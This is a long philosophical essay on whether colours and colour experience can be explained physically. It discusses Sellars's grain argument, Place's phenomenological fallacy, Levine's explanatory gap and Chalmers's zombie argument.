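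The dispositional account of colour also risks circularity. If "looks red" means "looks as if it is red", then a red thing is disposed to look as if it is disposed to look red, and so on without end. Christopher Peacocke avoids this by defining redness through a quality of the visual field, which he calls red*, but his definition uses a quality of experience to explain the colour of a tomato. A dispositionalist who wants to explain fully why tomatoes are red therefore has to explain an experience as well, so colour cannot serve as an independent example of how to explain consciousness.

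### Redness as an illusion

Eliminativists hold that tomatoes are not red. Byrne and Hilbert suspect this is the most popular view among colour scientists. Galileo held that colours exist only in consciousness and would vanish if there were no living creatures. The psychologist Stephen Palmer has written that colour is a property of our visual experiences, not of objects or lights.

The usual argument against a further quality of redness is that a tomato's reflectance and surface structure fully explain why we see it as we do. Byrne and Hilbert reply that this begs the question against anyone who thinks redness *is* a reflectance. The argument is stronger against primitivists, who believe that redness is a simple quality spread over the tomato's surface, different from any reflectance or power. A well-known example of such a quality is the pinkness of Wilfrid Sellars's ice cube, which is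 pink all the way through. The encyclopedia contrasts these simple colours with liquidity. Physical theory explains why liquids behave as they do, but no similar explanation leads from a reflectance to a simple quality of redness, so even if tomatoes had this quality, their having it would not follow from anything physicists know about their atoms.

Eliminativists think the argument by elimination fails for redness, as it does for ghosts, because neither atoms nor arrangements of atoms are red. Some eliminativists say that we mistake a quality of our own sensations for a quality of the tomato. Byrne and Hilbert object that sensations and brain states do not have the right colours, if they have any colours at all. Adam Pautz avoids this objection by holding that nothing has the redness we seem to see, just as nothing is a unicorn. Eliminativism need not change how people talk, and some philosophers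 recommend carrying on as if tomatoes were red because doing so is useful.

Locke is hard to classify. He said that colours are powers in objects, which makes him a dispositionalist, but he also wrote that redness is not in porphyry "at any time". McGinn, in *Colors and Powers*, sums up Locke's picture as colourless objects, made of colourless particles, that cause a certain type of sensation in us.

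### From light to the look of red

All these views are compatible with the physics of the quantum dot, and the explanation can continue from the crystal to the observer. When light of 660 nm enters an eye, it stimulates the cones most sensitive to long wavelengths more than those most sensitive to medium wavelengths. In a simplified version of a standard theory of colour vision, later cells subtract the medium-wavelength response from the long-wavelength response, and a positive result is the signal for red. Scientists can in principle trace that signal to the point where the person says "red" or picks the ripest tomato.

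The calculation for the dot gives an energy and the subtraction gives the strength of a signal, but neither gives the way red looks. The same equations would hold if 660 nm light looked green to everyone. Locke noticed the problem when he wrote that reason cannot show how the size, shape and motion of bodies should "produce in the mind the ideas of blue or yellow". Physicists have since learned how the particles in a tomato affect light, and physiologists how that light affects the eye, but nobody has shown why the result should look red.

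## The redness of experience

Wilfrid Sellars, who used a pink ice cube as his example, thought that the way a colour looks was harder to account for in terms of particles than anything else about a coloured thing. His "grain argument" gives a reason specific to experience for doubting that colourless particles could form something that sees pink or red, which is the kind of reason critics of negative composition ask for.

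### The ladder and the ice cube

Sellars (1962) agrees in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* that systems can have properties their parts lack. For example, pieces of wood can form a ladder although none of them is a ladder. This isn't mysterious, because being a ladder is just a matter of having parts with certain shapes and sizes, joined in certain ways.

The pink ice cube seems different because every region of it, however small, appears to be pink. Sellars calls this ultimate homogeneity. A cube with pink and green stripes has it too, since every region has some colour. A ladder doesn't, because half a rung is not a ladder. Sellars finds it implausible that being pink in this way could consist in colourless particles having certain qualities and standing in certain relations.

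Both examples rest on a general rule he calls the principle of reducibility. If an object is strictly a system of other objects, each of its properties must consist in the qualities of those objects and the relations between them. Ladders obey this principle, but a system of colourless particles that was pink in the way we see the ice cube as pink would violate it. So if the principle is true, no such system is pink in that way. On this view, the pink ice cube of everyday life is only how a system of particles appears to us.

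### From the ice cube to the sensation

If the pink is not in the ice cube, it must be somewhere else. Descartes and other early interpreters of modern physics moved colours into the perceiver's sensations. Sellars points out that this only postpones the problem. He imagines Descartes replying to someone who claims that sensations are just complicated events in the brain. Descartes would say that we took colours out of the physical world and put them into sensations, so if a sensation is nothing but particles interacting, colours are now nowhere, and we can no longer understand how anything could even *appear* coloured.

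Sellars argues that thoughts do not raise this difficulty because we identify a thought by its role. He compares this to following a foreign chess game by telegraph. We know that White has moved a pawn without knowing what the pawn is made of, since anything that moves as a pawn does counts as one. Likewise, brain activity could play the role of a thought. But we think of a sensation of pink as resembling pink things in quality, not in role. Sellars separated thoughts from sensations much as Chalmers later separated the easy problems from the hard one.

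The grain argument, applied to sensations, runs as follows:

1. If a sensation of pink is a state of a system of particles, its qualities consist in the qualities and relations of those particles.
2. A sensation of pink has a homogeneous quality, which every part of it shares, however small the part.
3. No homogeneous quality of this kind consists in the qualities and relations of particles that lack it.
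4. Therefore a sensation of pink is not a state of a system of particles.

The third premise is the safest. If we keep dividing a group of nerve cells, we reach single cells and eventually single particles, so a quality that belonged to every part of the group would belong to those particles too. One could accept this and infer from whole to part that the particles in the visual cortex are pink, but Sellars thinks it makes no sense to call the particles of physics coloured.

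He did not want to be a dualist either. Physics aims to explain every physical event by other physical events, so separate patches of colour would play no part in explaining why things look coloured to us. He suggested instead that particles may not be basic, but might be features of a continuous underlying process. Sensory qualities might be a further aspect of that process that occurs only in nervous systems. Landy (2019) explains in *Sellars's Argument for an Ontology of Absolute Processes* that Sellars later developed this into a theory of processes that happen without happening *to* anything. "It is raining" describes such a process, because the "it" does not refer to a thing that rains.

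On Sellars's theory, the processes that make up our sensations affect the other processes in the brain, so a description of the brain that used only the physics of lifeless matter would be incomplete. This is possible, but as with interactionism, nobody has found an event in a brain that requires such an explanation. The case for the theory therefore depends on the argument that led Sellars to it, and philosophers have attacked both of the remaining premises.

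### Can a structure have colours of its own?

The philosopher Reinhardt Grossmann, in *The Fourth Way*, rejects the principle of reducibility. He accepts that particles are colourless and that apples consist of particles, but he insists that apples are green. Anyone who infers that apples are not green must rely on a hidden premise, that structures have no properties beyond those of their parts and the relations between them. Grossmann thinks this premise is false, and that the ice cube is both a complicated structure of particles and literally pink.

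Sellars had already considered this kind of appeal to common sense, which he associated with G. E. Moore. The argument is that we know there are pink ice cubes, so there are some. He replied that this assumes the everyday picture of the world is true, which is the point in question. A picture can be good enough for daily life and still be wrong. But Sellars also admitted that his own principle needed a defence he had not given, so it is a weak reason to give up the belief that apples are green.

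Grossmann's more useful contribution is to separate two things people mean when they say that science has "reduced" a property:

- **Defining it away.** Suppose we invent the word "ground" to mean "green and round". An apple can be ground, but there is no third property here besides its colour and its shape. Grossmann takes Sellars to be saying something similar about ladders.
- **Deducing it by laws.** We can work out that a thing has the property from facts about its parts together with laws of nature. The property still exists, because a law cannot connect two properties unless both are real.

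He argues that nobody has eliminated colours by defining them in terms of atoms. Caesar could ask for green olives without knowing anything about atoms, so "green" is not shorthand for a description of atoms. He is right about the word, but Caesar could also ask for water without knowing about hydrogen and oxygen, and water is still H₂O.

According to Grossmann, physicists can use laws to deduce colours. They have discovered that a surface has a certain colour if and only if its atoms are in a certain state. It doesn't follow that only the state exists, so an apple can be green because of the state of its atoms.

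This reply has a problem because Grossmann's laws refer to colours themselves, whereas physicists predict the wavelength of light from a quantum dot using general laws about electrons that don't refer to redness. With laws like Grossmann's, we could deduce anything from anything. For example, if it were a law that brains in state S feel pain, we could deduce Anna's pain from the state of her brain. But property dualists believe in exactly such laws, so Grossmann's position, applied to brains, would be compatible with property dualism.

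The Australian philosopher David Armstrong made a related complaint in a letter to Grossmann, in which he also reported the views of J. J. C. Smart. He objected that extra laws linking colours to atomic states would be conspicuously unlike the rest of science. Herbert Feigl had called such laws "nomological danglers". Armstrong and Smart thought it more natural to say that the colour *is* the atomic structure. Then no law is needed to connect the two, just as none is needed to connect water with H₂O.

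Grossmann was not persuaded. He called the laws "shining jewels in the crown of science" but accused his opponents of mistaking a correlation for an identity. If every green thing were round and every round thing green, green would still be a colour and round a shape. Astronomers identified the morning star with the evening star because they found that the two had the same properties and the same path through space, not because they simply decided to. Colours and atomic states fail this test, he argued, because colours, unlike atomic states, can be more or less saturated.

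Grossmann is right that a perfect correlation does not prove an identity, but saturation is a poor example. Vivid red paint reflects long wavelengths and very little else, whereas pale pink paint reflects much of the light at all visible wavelengths and somewhat more at the long ones. So surfaces differ by degrees in a physical property that corresponds to saturation. Different atomic states can also produce the same colour, so an identity theorist would do better to identify colours with types of reflectance, as Byrne and Hilbert do. With that change, the identity theory explains the colours of *objects* at least as well as Grossmann's theory does, without his extra laws.

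It does not yet deal with how the paint looks. Descartes moved that look into the sensation, so an identity theorist also has to say that the sensation is a brain state. The grain argument is meant to rule this out.

### Is pink the same all the way through?

The grain argument therefore depends on whether a sensation of pink is homogeneous. C. A. Hooker wrote in 1977 that when he examined his own concepts, he found no idea of colours as simple and homogeneous, only ignorance about what colours are. In the passage Landy quotes, Hooker suspects that people slide from "I do not experience this as complex" to "I experience this as not complex".

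A phone screen illustrates the difference. A pink patch on the screen consists of tiny red, green and blue lights. We don't see the separate lights, but we also don't see that there are none. Sellars could answer that this proves only that the *screen* is not homogeneous. The look of the patch, he would say, is still homogeneous, and he wants to find a place for that look.

Daniel Dennett doubted that there was anything further to find a place for. Sellars had written in 1981 that there are obviously volumes of pink. Dennett agreed that a pink ice cube continues to exist in a dark refrigerator, but Sellars meant a different kind of pink, which Dennett did not find obvious at all.

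Sellars believed in the redness of experience because seeing differs from merely thinking. Suppose Max tells Anna that there is a red book on the table, and she believes him. Then she walks in and sees it. On Sellars's account, she has the same thought both times, but the second time red is "somehow" present in the experience. The same is true if she hallucinates the book, even though there is then no red object for the red to belong to. According to *Wilfrid Sellars' Refutation of Physical Reductive Materialism* (1982), Sellars also kept such qualities because, without them, a scientific theory would have no observations of its own to rest on and would lose contact with the world it describes.

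Dennett thought seeing differs from thinking in how the belief came about. Others have suggested that a particular arrangement of particles could account for the difference. Nobody in this debate denies the difference, but the difference alone does not show that anything is pink all the way through. James McGilvray argued from grammar that, just as a freshly painted bench need not be fresh, perhaps a person can sense something "homogeneously" without anything homogeneous inside them.

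David Rosenthal has constructed the best argument for homogeneity, although he rejects Sellars's conclusion. To pick out part of a pink patch, we have to draw a boundary around it, at least in imagination, and a visible boundary is a contrast in colour. The part inside the boundary must therefore have a colour of its own. The same holds for any part of that part, so we could never pick out a colourless piece. Rosenthal extends this to sensations because we understand them by analogy with coloured surfaces.

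The argument applies to every part we can pick out by sight. Rosenthal notes that a coloured surface also has parts too small to see, which may have no colour. Similarly, he says, we are aware of sensations as homogeneous, but our awareness may not reveal what they are like in themselves. He thinks Sellars missed this because Sellars assumed that sensations are always conscious and so must be as they appear.

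Landy considers this an astonishing mistake to attribute to Sellars, who was famous for denying that we can know what kind of thing an experience is just by having it. He defends Sellars with an argument from Immanuel Kant that to represent any object, we have to mark off its parts and think of each as having some quality, whether colour, sound or resistance to pressure. This is true even of things too small to perceive, since Kant held that we conceive of them as they would appear to sharper senses. According to Landy, if we can represent objects only as homogeneous, it makes no sense to talk of how they might be apart from every way of representing them. Rosenthal's contrast between how sensations seem and how they are would then disappear.

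This defence is ingenious, but it relies on inferring how things are from how we must think of them, and that step needs Kant's philosophy as well as Sellars's. Landy concedes that some readers will find the Kantian claims less plausible than the homogeneity of colour. The defence also makes homogeneity a feature of all objects, including stones, so homogeneity is no longer peculiar to sensations. Physicists, meanwhile, describe electrons by their mass, charge and spin, and leaving out any quality like a colour does not make their predictions less accurate.

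Homogeneity is therefore too uncertain to support the grain argument. Some of Sellars's sympathizers have looked for a way to avoid relying on it. *Sellars without homogeneity* (2000) calls his demand for a new kind of physical theory the most puzzling part of his philosophy. One could instead return to the simpler contrast Sellars began with. Even if a sensation of pink has smallest parts, it does not *seem* to consist of charges and positions the way a ladder consists of rungs and rails.

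Rosenthal's own theory is meant to explain this impression away. On his view, sensory qualities are fixed by how they resemble and differ from one another, so the quality involved in seeing orange is the one between those for red and yellow. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) sees no reason why an objective account should describe each quality on its own, since many things are best understood through their relations. States of nerve cells can resemble and differ from one another in the required pattern, as Sellars himself accepted. It remains an open question whether that pattern is all there is to the look of orange.

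### The sweater and minus one

In 2010, Mitchell Porter began an exchange about this on the online forum LessWrong. Porter granted that the redness of an apple belongs to the experience and not to the apple itself, but insisted that *something* is red. Porter asked where the redness is if there is nothing but particles in empty space, and neither the particles nor the space is red.

One reader replied that the lack of colour in particles is no more puzzling than the fact that no particle is a sweater. Sewing on the sleeves creates a sweater without creating any particles, and shredding it destroys the sweater without destroying any particles. Similarly, a brain in certain arrangements has the experience of seeing red, and a shredded brain does not.

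Porter answered that a sweater, leaving aside its purpose, is an object of a certain size, shape and substance, and we can see how arranging atoms could produce each of these. Porter argued that nobody can see, even in principle, how arranging atoms could produce redness. Porter called the belief that it does "physicalist faith" and compared it to expecting to reach −1 by starting at 1 and repeatedly adding 1.

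The sweater example is like Sellars's ladder because being a sweater consists in the qualities and relations of the parts. It therefore has the same weakness as comparing consciousness to traffic, and it does not count against Porter's position.

The comparison with numbers is no better. We can prove that adding positive numbers never gives −1, because adding a positive number to a positive total always gives a positive total. An equivalent proof about redness would need the premise that rearranging colourless things always produces something colourless, which is the point in dispute. Galen's argument about the needle has the same gap. Another reader raised this objection, asking how Porter could know as much about matter and neurons as we know about numbers, whose rules we chose ourselves.

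There is even a sense in which positive numbers can sum to −1, as the discussion went on to mention. Consider the endless series in which each number is double the one before:

> s = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …

Everything after the first 1 is twice the whole series, so s = 1 + 2s, and the only ordinary number that satisfies this equation is −1. Yet if we stop after any number of terms, the total is positive:

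> 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1

We get −1 only by changing what we mean by the sum of a series. Porter could welcome this result, since his solution was to change our account of the ingredients rather than add more of them.

In a related exchange, another participant, CronoDAS, used a diamond as the example instead of the sweater. We can define a diamond as carbon atoms in a particular pattern. There must also be a mathematical function that returns "true" for any arrangement of particles that includes a brain experiencing green and "false" for any other, though we don't know that function yet.

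Such a function may well exist, but it would only sort arrangements into two groups. A property dualist who thinks that a law of nature links brain states to experiences can accept the same function. As Grossmann said about colours and atomic states, the fact that two things always go together does not show that they are one thing. In the case of diamonds, we can also see that being a diamond consists in having one of the right arrangements.

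In *State your physical account of experienced color*, Porter asked readers to picture the atoms in a working brain, with waves of ions crossing the membranes of nerve cells, then to look at the green word "Less" at the top of the web page and say which aspect of those moving atoms is green. Porter saw only three options: deny that anything is green, become a dualist, or seek a new physics that includes the qualities of experience among its basic ingredients. Porter favoured the last, and hoped that an experience might turn out to be a single complex quantum state rather than many separate particles.

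One commenter objected that, with any new theory, someone could still ask why the part Porter labelled "consciousness" was conscious. Porter replied that the problem was not the precision of physical laws but the objects physicists describe, which lack the properties that experience has. This is a fair answer if the new theory includes greenness from the start, but such a theory would assume greenness without explaining it. Describing the brain as a quantum system would not help by itself.

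Others asked why Porter had chosen colour rather than shape. The atoms in a brain do not spell "Less" either, yet few people think that seeing a word's shape is beyond physics. Someone answered that programmers know how to give a computer an internal model of a shape, but nobody knows how to write a "seeRed()" function. However, a computer can store a colour as easily as a shape. If storing a number for red is not seeing red, then storing the coordinates of a triangle is not seeing a triangle either. The problem therefore arises for all visual experience, although colour makes it vivid.

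### Does an experience of red have to be red?

Porter's challenge assumes that if Anna experiences green, something in her must be green. The philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place had rejected this assumption in a 1956 article arguing that consciousness could be a process in the brain. He called it the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of supposing that when we describe how things look, we are describing the literal properties of objects on a kind of internal cinema screen.

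Place used the example of an after-image, the patch of colour that people see for a while after staring at a bright light. According to Place, someone who reports a green after-image is saying that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light. They are not reporting a green object. We first learn the names of colours from things around us, and only later use them to describe our experiences. So if a scientist opened the person's skull and found nothing green, that would not conflict with the report.

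A commenter on Porter's post made a similar reply about antiprotons. The neurons we use to think about antiprotons are not antiprotons, but nobody concludes that we must become dualists or deny that antiprotons exist.

Place's point defeats the demand to find something green among the atoms, and it also weakens the grain argument. A computer file can specify a pink square with one short instruction to fill the area with a single colour. The file is not pink or square, and no part of it corresponds to the square's lower left corner. If the brain represents colours in a similar way, an experience *of* something homogeneous need not itself be homogeneous, and its parts need not match the parts of the scene.

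Sellars did not commit the fallacy in its crudest form. In a 1967 passage that Landy quotes, he wrote that a perceiver's states have characteristics that are like colours "without being colours". These characteristics must resemble and differ from one another as colours do, or they could not explain why Anna says "red" on some occasions and "blue" on others. Place can accept this, since brain states can have that pattern, but he need not accept that brain states are also homogeneous like the surfaces they represent.

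Place's reply also helps to state the argument by elimination correctly. Anna has an experience of red, and presumably none of her atoms has one. If there is nothing but atoms and their arrangements, it follows that an arrangement of atoms has an experience of red. This does not require anything inside her head to be red. It would be a mistake to argue that her experience is itself red, that none of her atoms is red, and that some arrangement of atoms inside her must therefore be red. On Place's view, the first premise of that argument is false.

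The reply does not explain why she has the experience. When Place describes a green after-image as the sort of experience people have when they look at something green, he compares the two experiences without describing what either is like. The computer file specifies a pink square, but presumably nothing looks pink to the file. The comparison with antiprotons has the same limit, because someone can think about antiprotons without anything looking any particular way to them, whereas there is something it is like to see green. Place has removed the need for a patch of colour in the brain, but we still need to explain why the brain's activity makes anything look coloured to anyone.

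## The explanatory gap between atoms and consciousness

Scientists can often explain why an arrangement of atoms has a property that none of its atoms has. If they could explain consciousness this way, the explanation would show directly that unconscious atoms can form a conscious being, and nobody would need to reach that conclusion by elimination. Many philosophers think consciousness cannot be explained this way, and some conclude that it is not physical.

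### How water comes to be liquid

No water molecule is liquid. A liquid keeps nearly the same volume, resists squeezing and flows to fit its container, and a single molecule can do none of these things. Many molecules together can:

| What liquid water does | What its molecules do |
|---|---|
| It keeps nearly the same volume. | Neighbouring molecules attract one another, and few move fast enough to escape. |
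| It resists squeezing. | Molecules that come too close repel one another strongly. |
| It flows to fit its container. | Molecules have enough energy to break away from their neighbours and join new ones, so they slide past one another when gravity pulls on them. |

If we cool the water below its freezing point, the molecules no longer have enough energy to change neighbours. Each one vibrates around a fixed place in a crystal, and the water is ice.

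The philosopher Joseph Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It’s Like*, gives a similar explanation of boiling. Some fast molecules near the surface escape into the air, which is evaporation. The pressure they exert, called the vapour pressure, rises as the water gets hotter. When it equals the pressure of the air above, large bubbles form within the water, and the water boils. A standard formula connects the boiling point T with the air pressure p:

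> ln(p/p₀) = (L/R)(1/T₀ − 1/T)

L is the energy needed to free a fixed number of molecules from the liquid (about 41 kilojoules per mole for water), R is the gas constant, and T₀ is the boiling point at a known pressure p₀. Temperatures are in kelvin. Water boils at 373 K (100°C) at sea level. At the top of Everest, the air pressure is about a third of its sea-level value, and the formula gives a boiling point of about 344 K (71°C).

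Levine claims that if we knew this story in enough detail and kept the rest of chemistry the same, we could not conceive of H₂O failing to boil at 212°F at sea level. Seeger points out in *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument* that such a story leads to a conclusion about *water* only if we add the premise that water is H₂O.

### Reductive explanation

Philosophers call this kind of explanation reductive. Levine divides it into two stages:

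1. Analyse the property by what it does.
2. Show that the parts, given how they behave, do it.

The first stage mostly involves thinking about our concepts, and the second mostly involves experiments. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) argues that almost everything in nature except consciousness fits this pattern. To explain reproduction, for example, biologists show how one organism produces another. They usually refer to cells, and leave other scientists to explain cells in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

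A reductive explanation need not be illuminating. A list of every molecular motion in a student's brain might explain how she learned a poem, though nobody could follow it. Chalmers thinks the list would still remove any mystery about whether something extra was going on. A single reductive explanation also need not cover every case, since temperature, for instance, consists of different things in different materials.

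Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Angry Atoms* applies the pattern to a harder case, anger. We can easily imagine a hand made of tiny billiard balls, because hands and billiard balls both push on things. But anger can make someone insult an enemy behind his back or hide scorpions in his tent at night. A hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computation would see no way for billiard balls to do that unless the balls themselves were angry.

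The chess program shows how parts that only push and pull can select an action for its consequences, and its transistors do not have to resemble chess pieces to do this. Yudkowsky suggests that a person also rates possible outcomes, and that the molecules in wine can change those ratings by acting on the molecules in the brain that produce them. We therefore analyse anger by what it makes people do, then look for a mechanism that produces that behaviour. Nobody can picture the whole process by which nerve cells produce a plan for revenge, but we can understand the principle at each stage.

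Yudkowsky limits this explanation to angry *behaviour*. One reader commented that a programmer could build a machine that acted angry and seemed to have intentions, but that whether it felt anything would be a separate question.

### Why the pattern seems to fail for consciousness

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, introduced the phrase "explanatory gap". He compares two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
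- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and philosophers use their firing as a stand-in for whatever physical activity goes with pain. We think of heat as whatever makes the mercury in a thermometer expand, makes some gases rise, and so on. Physics shows how moving molecules do these things, so the only thing about heat left to explain is the sensation of warmth.

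The statement about pain also explains why Anna pulls her hand away when she touches a hot stove. The damage excites nerve endings, which excite her C-fibres, which set off the movement. But pain also feels a certain way, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres explains why it feels that way, or like anything at all. Levine makes the same point about colour, arguing that we can just as easily imagine the brain activity behind seeing red coming with the look of green.

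The difficulty arises in the first stage of the explanation, because we can analyse liquidity and angry behaviour by what they do, but our concept of how pain feels is not a concept of something it does. We could define pain as whatever makes people withdraw from damage and complain about it, but Chalmers thinks this would replace the question of how pain feels with a different one. Physicists could explain heat and leave the sensation of warmth for later, but an explanation of consciousness has to cover the sensation itself.

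The link between pain and C-fibres may be a basic fact, like the strength of gravity, which physicists do not explain by anything more basic. Levine accepts that some facts may be like this, but he thinks it would be odd, if materialism were true, for such facts to appear only in highly organized systems such as brains. A materialist expects complicated things to follow from simpler ones. A dualist or panpsychist has less reason to find this odd, since both already believe in basic facts about consciousness.

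The gap also makes it hard to know which arrangements of atoms are conscious. Levine imagines aliens who behave just as we do when we are in pain but have hydraulic nervous systems, whose "D-valves" open when our C-fibres would fire. The aliens feel no pain if pain is C-fibre firing, but they do if pain is either C-fibre firing or D-valve opening. Our own case fits both theories, and if we cannot see why C-fibre firing is painful, we cannot tell which of its features matter for pain.

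### From "not explained" to "not physical"

Some philosophers use the gap to argue that physicalism is false. Their argument goes through three claims:

1. **Not explained.** No physical account explains why brain activity comes with experience.
2. **Not entailed.** The physical truths about the world do not entail that anyone is conscious.
3. **Not physical.** Consciousness is something over and above the physical.

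Here, the physical truths entail another truth only if someone who knew them all and reasoned perfectly could work out that truth without further evidence. Philosophers call this *a priori* entailment.

The best-known argument for the second claim uses zombies, which are physical duplicates of people without any experience. Chalmers builds up to them from the example of a robot controlled by a huge population of people, each doing the job of one nerve cell. He suspects that this system would be conscious, but we can suppose without contradiction that it would not be. The same is true of a silicon copy of a brain. Chalmers sees no reason why replacing the silicon with nerve cells, organized in the same way, would make the absence of experience contradictory. If he is right, the idea of a zombie is coherent.

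Let P be all the physical truths, together with the statement that nothing exists beyond what they require, and let Q be the truths about consciousness. The full argument is:

> We can coherently conceive of P being true and Q false.
> If we can coherently conceive of this, it is possible.
> If physicalism is true, it is impossible.
> Therefore physicalism is false.

Chalmers thinks that laws of nature link brain activity to experience, so any real duplicate of Anna would be conscious. He claims only that the world could have had different laws, so the argument does not require zombies to exist.

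Critics object that nobody can imagine a whole brain, with its billions of nerve cells. Chalmers replies that we do not have to, because the detail could matter only by making the brain better at perceiving, categorizing and reporting, and we can imagine a zombie that does all these things. He admits that people sometimes think they have conceived of something without noticing that it is incoherent. For example, someone might think they have imagined that Fermat's last theorem is false, when they have only imagined mathematicians announcing a counterexample. But he thinks critics should say where the contradiction in the idea of a zombie lies.

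This puts too much of the burden on the critics. Fermat stated his last theorem more than 350 years before anyone proved that denying it leads to a contradiction. Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a zombie, which is some evidence that there is none, but it is far from a proof.

Besides zombies, Chalmers uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If so, she could not have worked it out from the physical facts. Another of his arguments starts from the problem of other minds. However much we know about a mouse's body, we can still wonder whether the mouse has experiences, but we cannot wonder in the same way whether it is alive.

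### Could more science close the gap?

The most natural objection is that science is unfinished. People have often declared something impossible to explain shortly before somebody explained it. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, says that mainstream scientists stopped believing in special mental forces only in the mid-twentieth century, when they understood the chemistry and electricity of nerve cells in detail. Kistler, in *The Material Mind* (published in English in 2025), points out that a ruby is red, but the aluminium, oxygen and chromium in it are not. Some philosophers in the early twentieth century thought that nobody could ever predict a chemical compound's properties from those of its atoms, and quantum physics proved them wrong. Kistler infers that properties that seem irreducible today will probably turn out to be reducible too.

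How much this record supports physicalism depends on whether any of the closed gaps resembled the gap about consciousness. Chalmers argues that none did. The vitalists, who thought life needed something more than chemistry, asked how a merely physical system could reproduce and repair itself, not why reproduction and repair should be accompanied by life. Paul Churchland imagined an earlier philosopher who insisted that physics could never explain light, because a universe with all the same electromagnetic waves might be completely dark. Chalmers replies that such a universe would be dark only in the sense that nobody in it had the experience of seeing.

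He is probably right about life and light, but anger is a better example for his opponents. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer might have protested that atoms can push on an arm but cannot make anyone *want* anything, yet much of what we mean by wanting turned out to be something a mechanism can do. People can therefore be wrong about which parts of the mind we can analyse by their effects, which is a reason not to be certain about pain. Still, nobody has yet closed an explanatory gap about how something feels.

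Daniel Dennett holds that pain is no exception. When he examines his own mind, he finds only reactions and abilities, and he thinks nothing would be left without them. Chalmers answers with a comparison he credits to Gregg Rosenberg. If we take away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour remains, but a colour also has brightness and saturation. So even if experience cannot exist without its functions, it may be more than those functions.

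Daniel Stoljar, in *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006), suggests that we are missing a whole type of fact. He imagines slugs that live on a mosaic made of triangles and wedges shaped like pie slices. The slugs can detect triangles and whole circles but not wedges. They could never work out how triangles make a circle, and some of them might wrongly decide that the circles, which consist of wedges, are not made of tiles at all. If we are similarly ignorant of some non-experiential facts about matter, then when we think we are conceiving of a complete duplicate of Anna, we may be leaving out what makes her conscious.

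In *The Psychophysical Nexus*, Nagel (2002) accepts that experience is real and cannot be reduced to anything else, but he explores the idea that it is necessarily connected to the brain in a way we cannot see with our present concepts.

Chalmers usually replies to such suggestions that physics describes only structure and how it changes, and that from these we can deduce only more structure and change. This reply is strong against anyone who expects more physics of the same kind to close the gap, but weaker against Stoljar, because the facts he thinks we are missing might be of another kind. Stoljar gives us no way to find these facts, so his suggestion lowers our confidence in the zombie argument but doesn't explain how unfeeling atoms could produce a feeling.

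### Is consciousness the only thing not entailed?

In 1999, Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued that reductive explanation does not require *a priori* entailment. They imagined a woman who does not know that water consists of molecules, but who has a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of boiling H₂O. She still could not deduce that *water* is boiling, because for all she knows, the liquid she calls water is something else. Yet scientists have explained why water boils. If that explanation does not require an entailment, the lack of one should not count against physicalism about consciousness.

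Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, reply that the woman needs more information. They give her four things:

- P, all the microphysical truths
- Q, all the truths about what experiences are like
- T, the statement that there is nothing else
- I, a "you are here" marker that tells her who and when she is

She now knows where all the H₂O is, how it behaves, how it looks and tastes, and that it fills the lakes and taps around her. Chalmers and Jackson argue that she needs no more evidence to conclude that water is H₂O and that it is boiling.

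She does not need a definition of water either. They compare her judgement with an example by Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, but the belief is false. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, and by luck, Brown is in Barcelona. Most philosophers see at once that Smith does not *know* this, though they have never agreed on a definition of knowledge.

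Chalmers and Jackson include Q because we recognize water partly by how it looks and feels. To test whether consciousness fits the pattern, we have to remove Q and ask whether the other three parts of the information imply it. They leave this question open but point out that the argument they used for water would not work for consciousness.

They have the better argument about water. The woman mainly lacks information about her surroundings, and no amount of such information would tell Mary what red looks like. But other philosophers doubt that even ordinary explanations are this transparent. In *The Ground Between the Gaps*, Schaffer argues that every step from parts to a whole depends on some substantive principle. For instance, we can coherently suppose "ghost" H₂O that has no causal powers and so would never boil. Similarly, Kistler thinks that scientists discover by experiment, not by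 analysing concepts, how the properties of wholes depend on their parts.

For example, Chalmers and Jackson consider whether we could know by pure reasoning that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, and they say that we can add any such principle to P if necessary. This is fair because principles about mass apply to all matter, as do the laws that rule out ghost H₂O, whereas a principle linking certain brain states to pain would apply only to things like brains. So Schaffer may be right that both explanations need a bridge, but physics already includes the one for water.

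The gap remains even if Block and Stalnaker are right. According to Seeger, Levine no longer requires *a priori* entailment in his later writings. He accepts that water is H₂O because this explains so much of what water does, but objects that identifying pain with C-fibre firing does not explain how pain feels.

### Could consciousness be physical anyway?

The last step, from "not entailed" to "not physical", is the most controversial. Levine himself rejects it. Our concepts can let us conceive of things that are impossible given how the world is. People could once easily conceive that water was not H₂O, but if water is H₂O, there could never have been water without H₂O.

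Saul Kripke had already argued that identifying pain with the firing of C-fibres raises a problem that identifying heat with the motion of molecules does not. When people seem to imagine heat without the motion of molecules, he said, they are imagining something else that causes the sensation of heat. Because that is possible, heat seems as if it could have been something other than the motion of molecules. We cannot explain the apparent possibility of pain without C-fibre firing in the same way, because anything that feels like pain *is* pain. Anyone who identifies pain with C-fibre firing therefore needs another explanation of why they seem separable.

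Levine agrees that heat and pain differ in this respect, but he does not agree that the difference shows what is possible. He says Kripke's conclusion depends on the Cartesian assumption that sufficiently clear ideas show us how things really could be. Chalmers defends a version of this assumption in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. In his view, a coherent conception always describes some real possibility, even if we use the wrong words for it. For example, "water that is not H₂O" describes a possible world in which a different liquid is clear and drinkable. "A zombie" would then describe a possible world with the same physical structure as ours but no experience.

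Even this would not refute everyone who thinks consciousness depends only on matter. A world could match ours in everything physics describes but differ in the underlying nature of its atoms. If that nature makes Anna conscious, her zombie is not a complete material duplicate of her.

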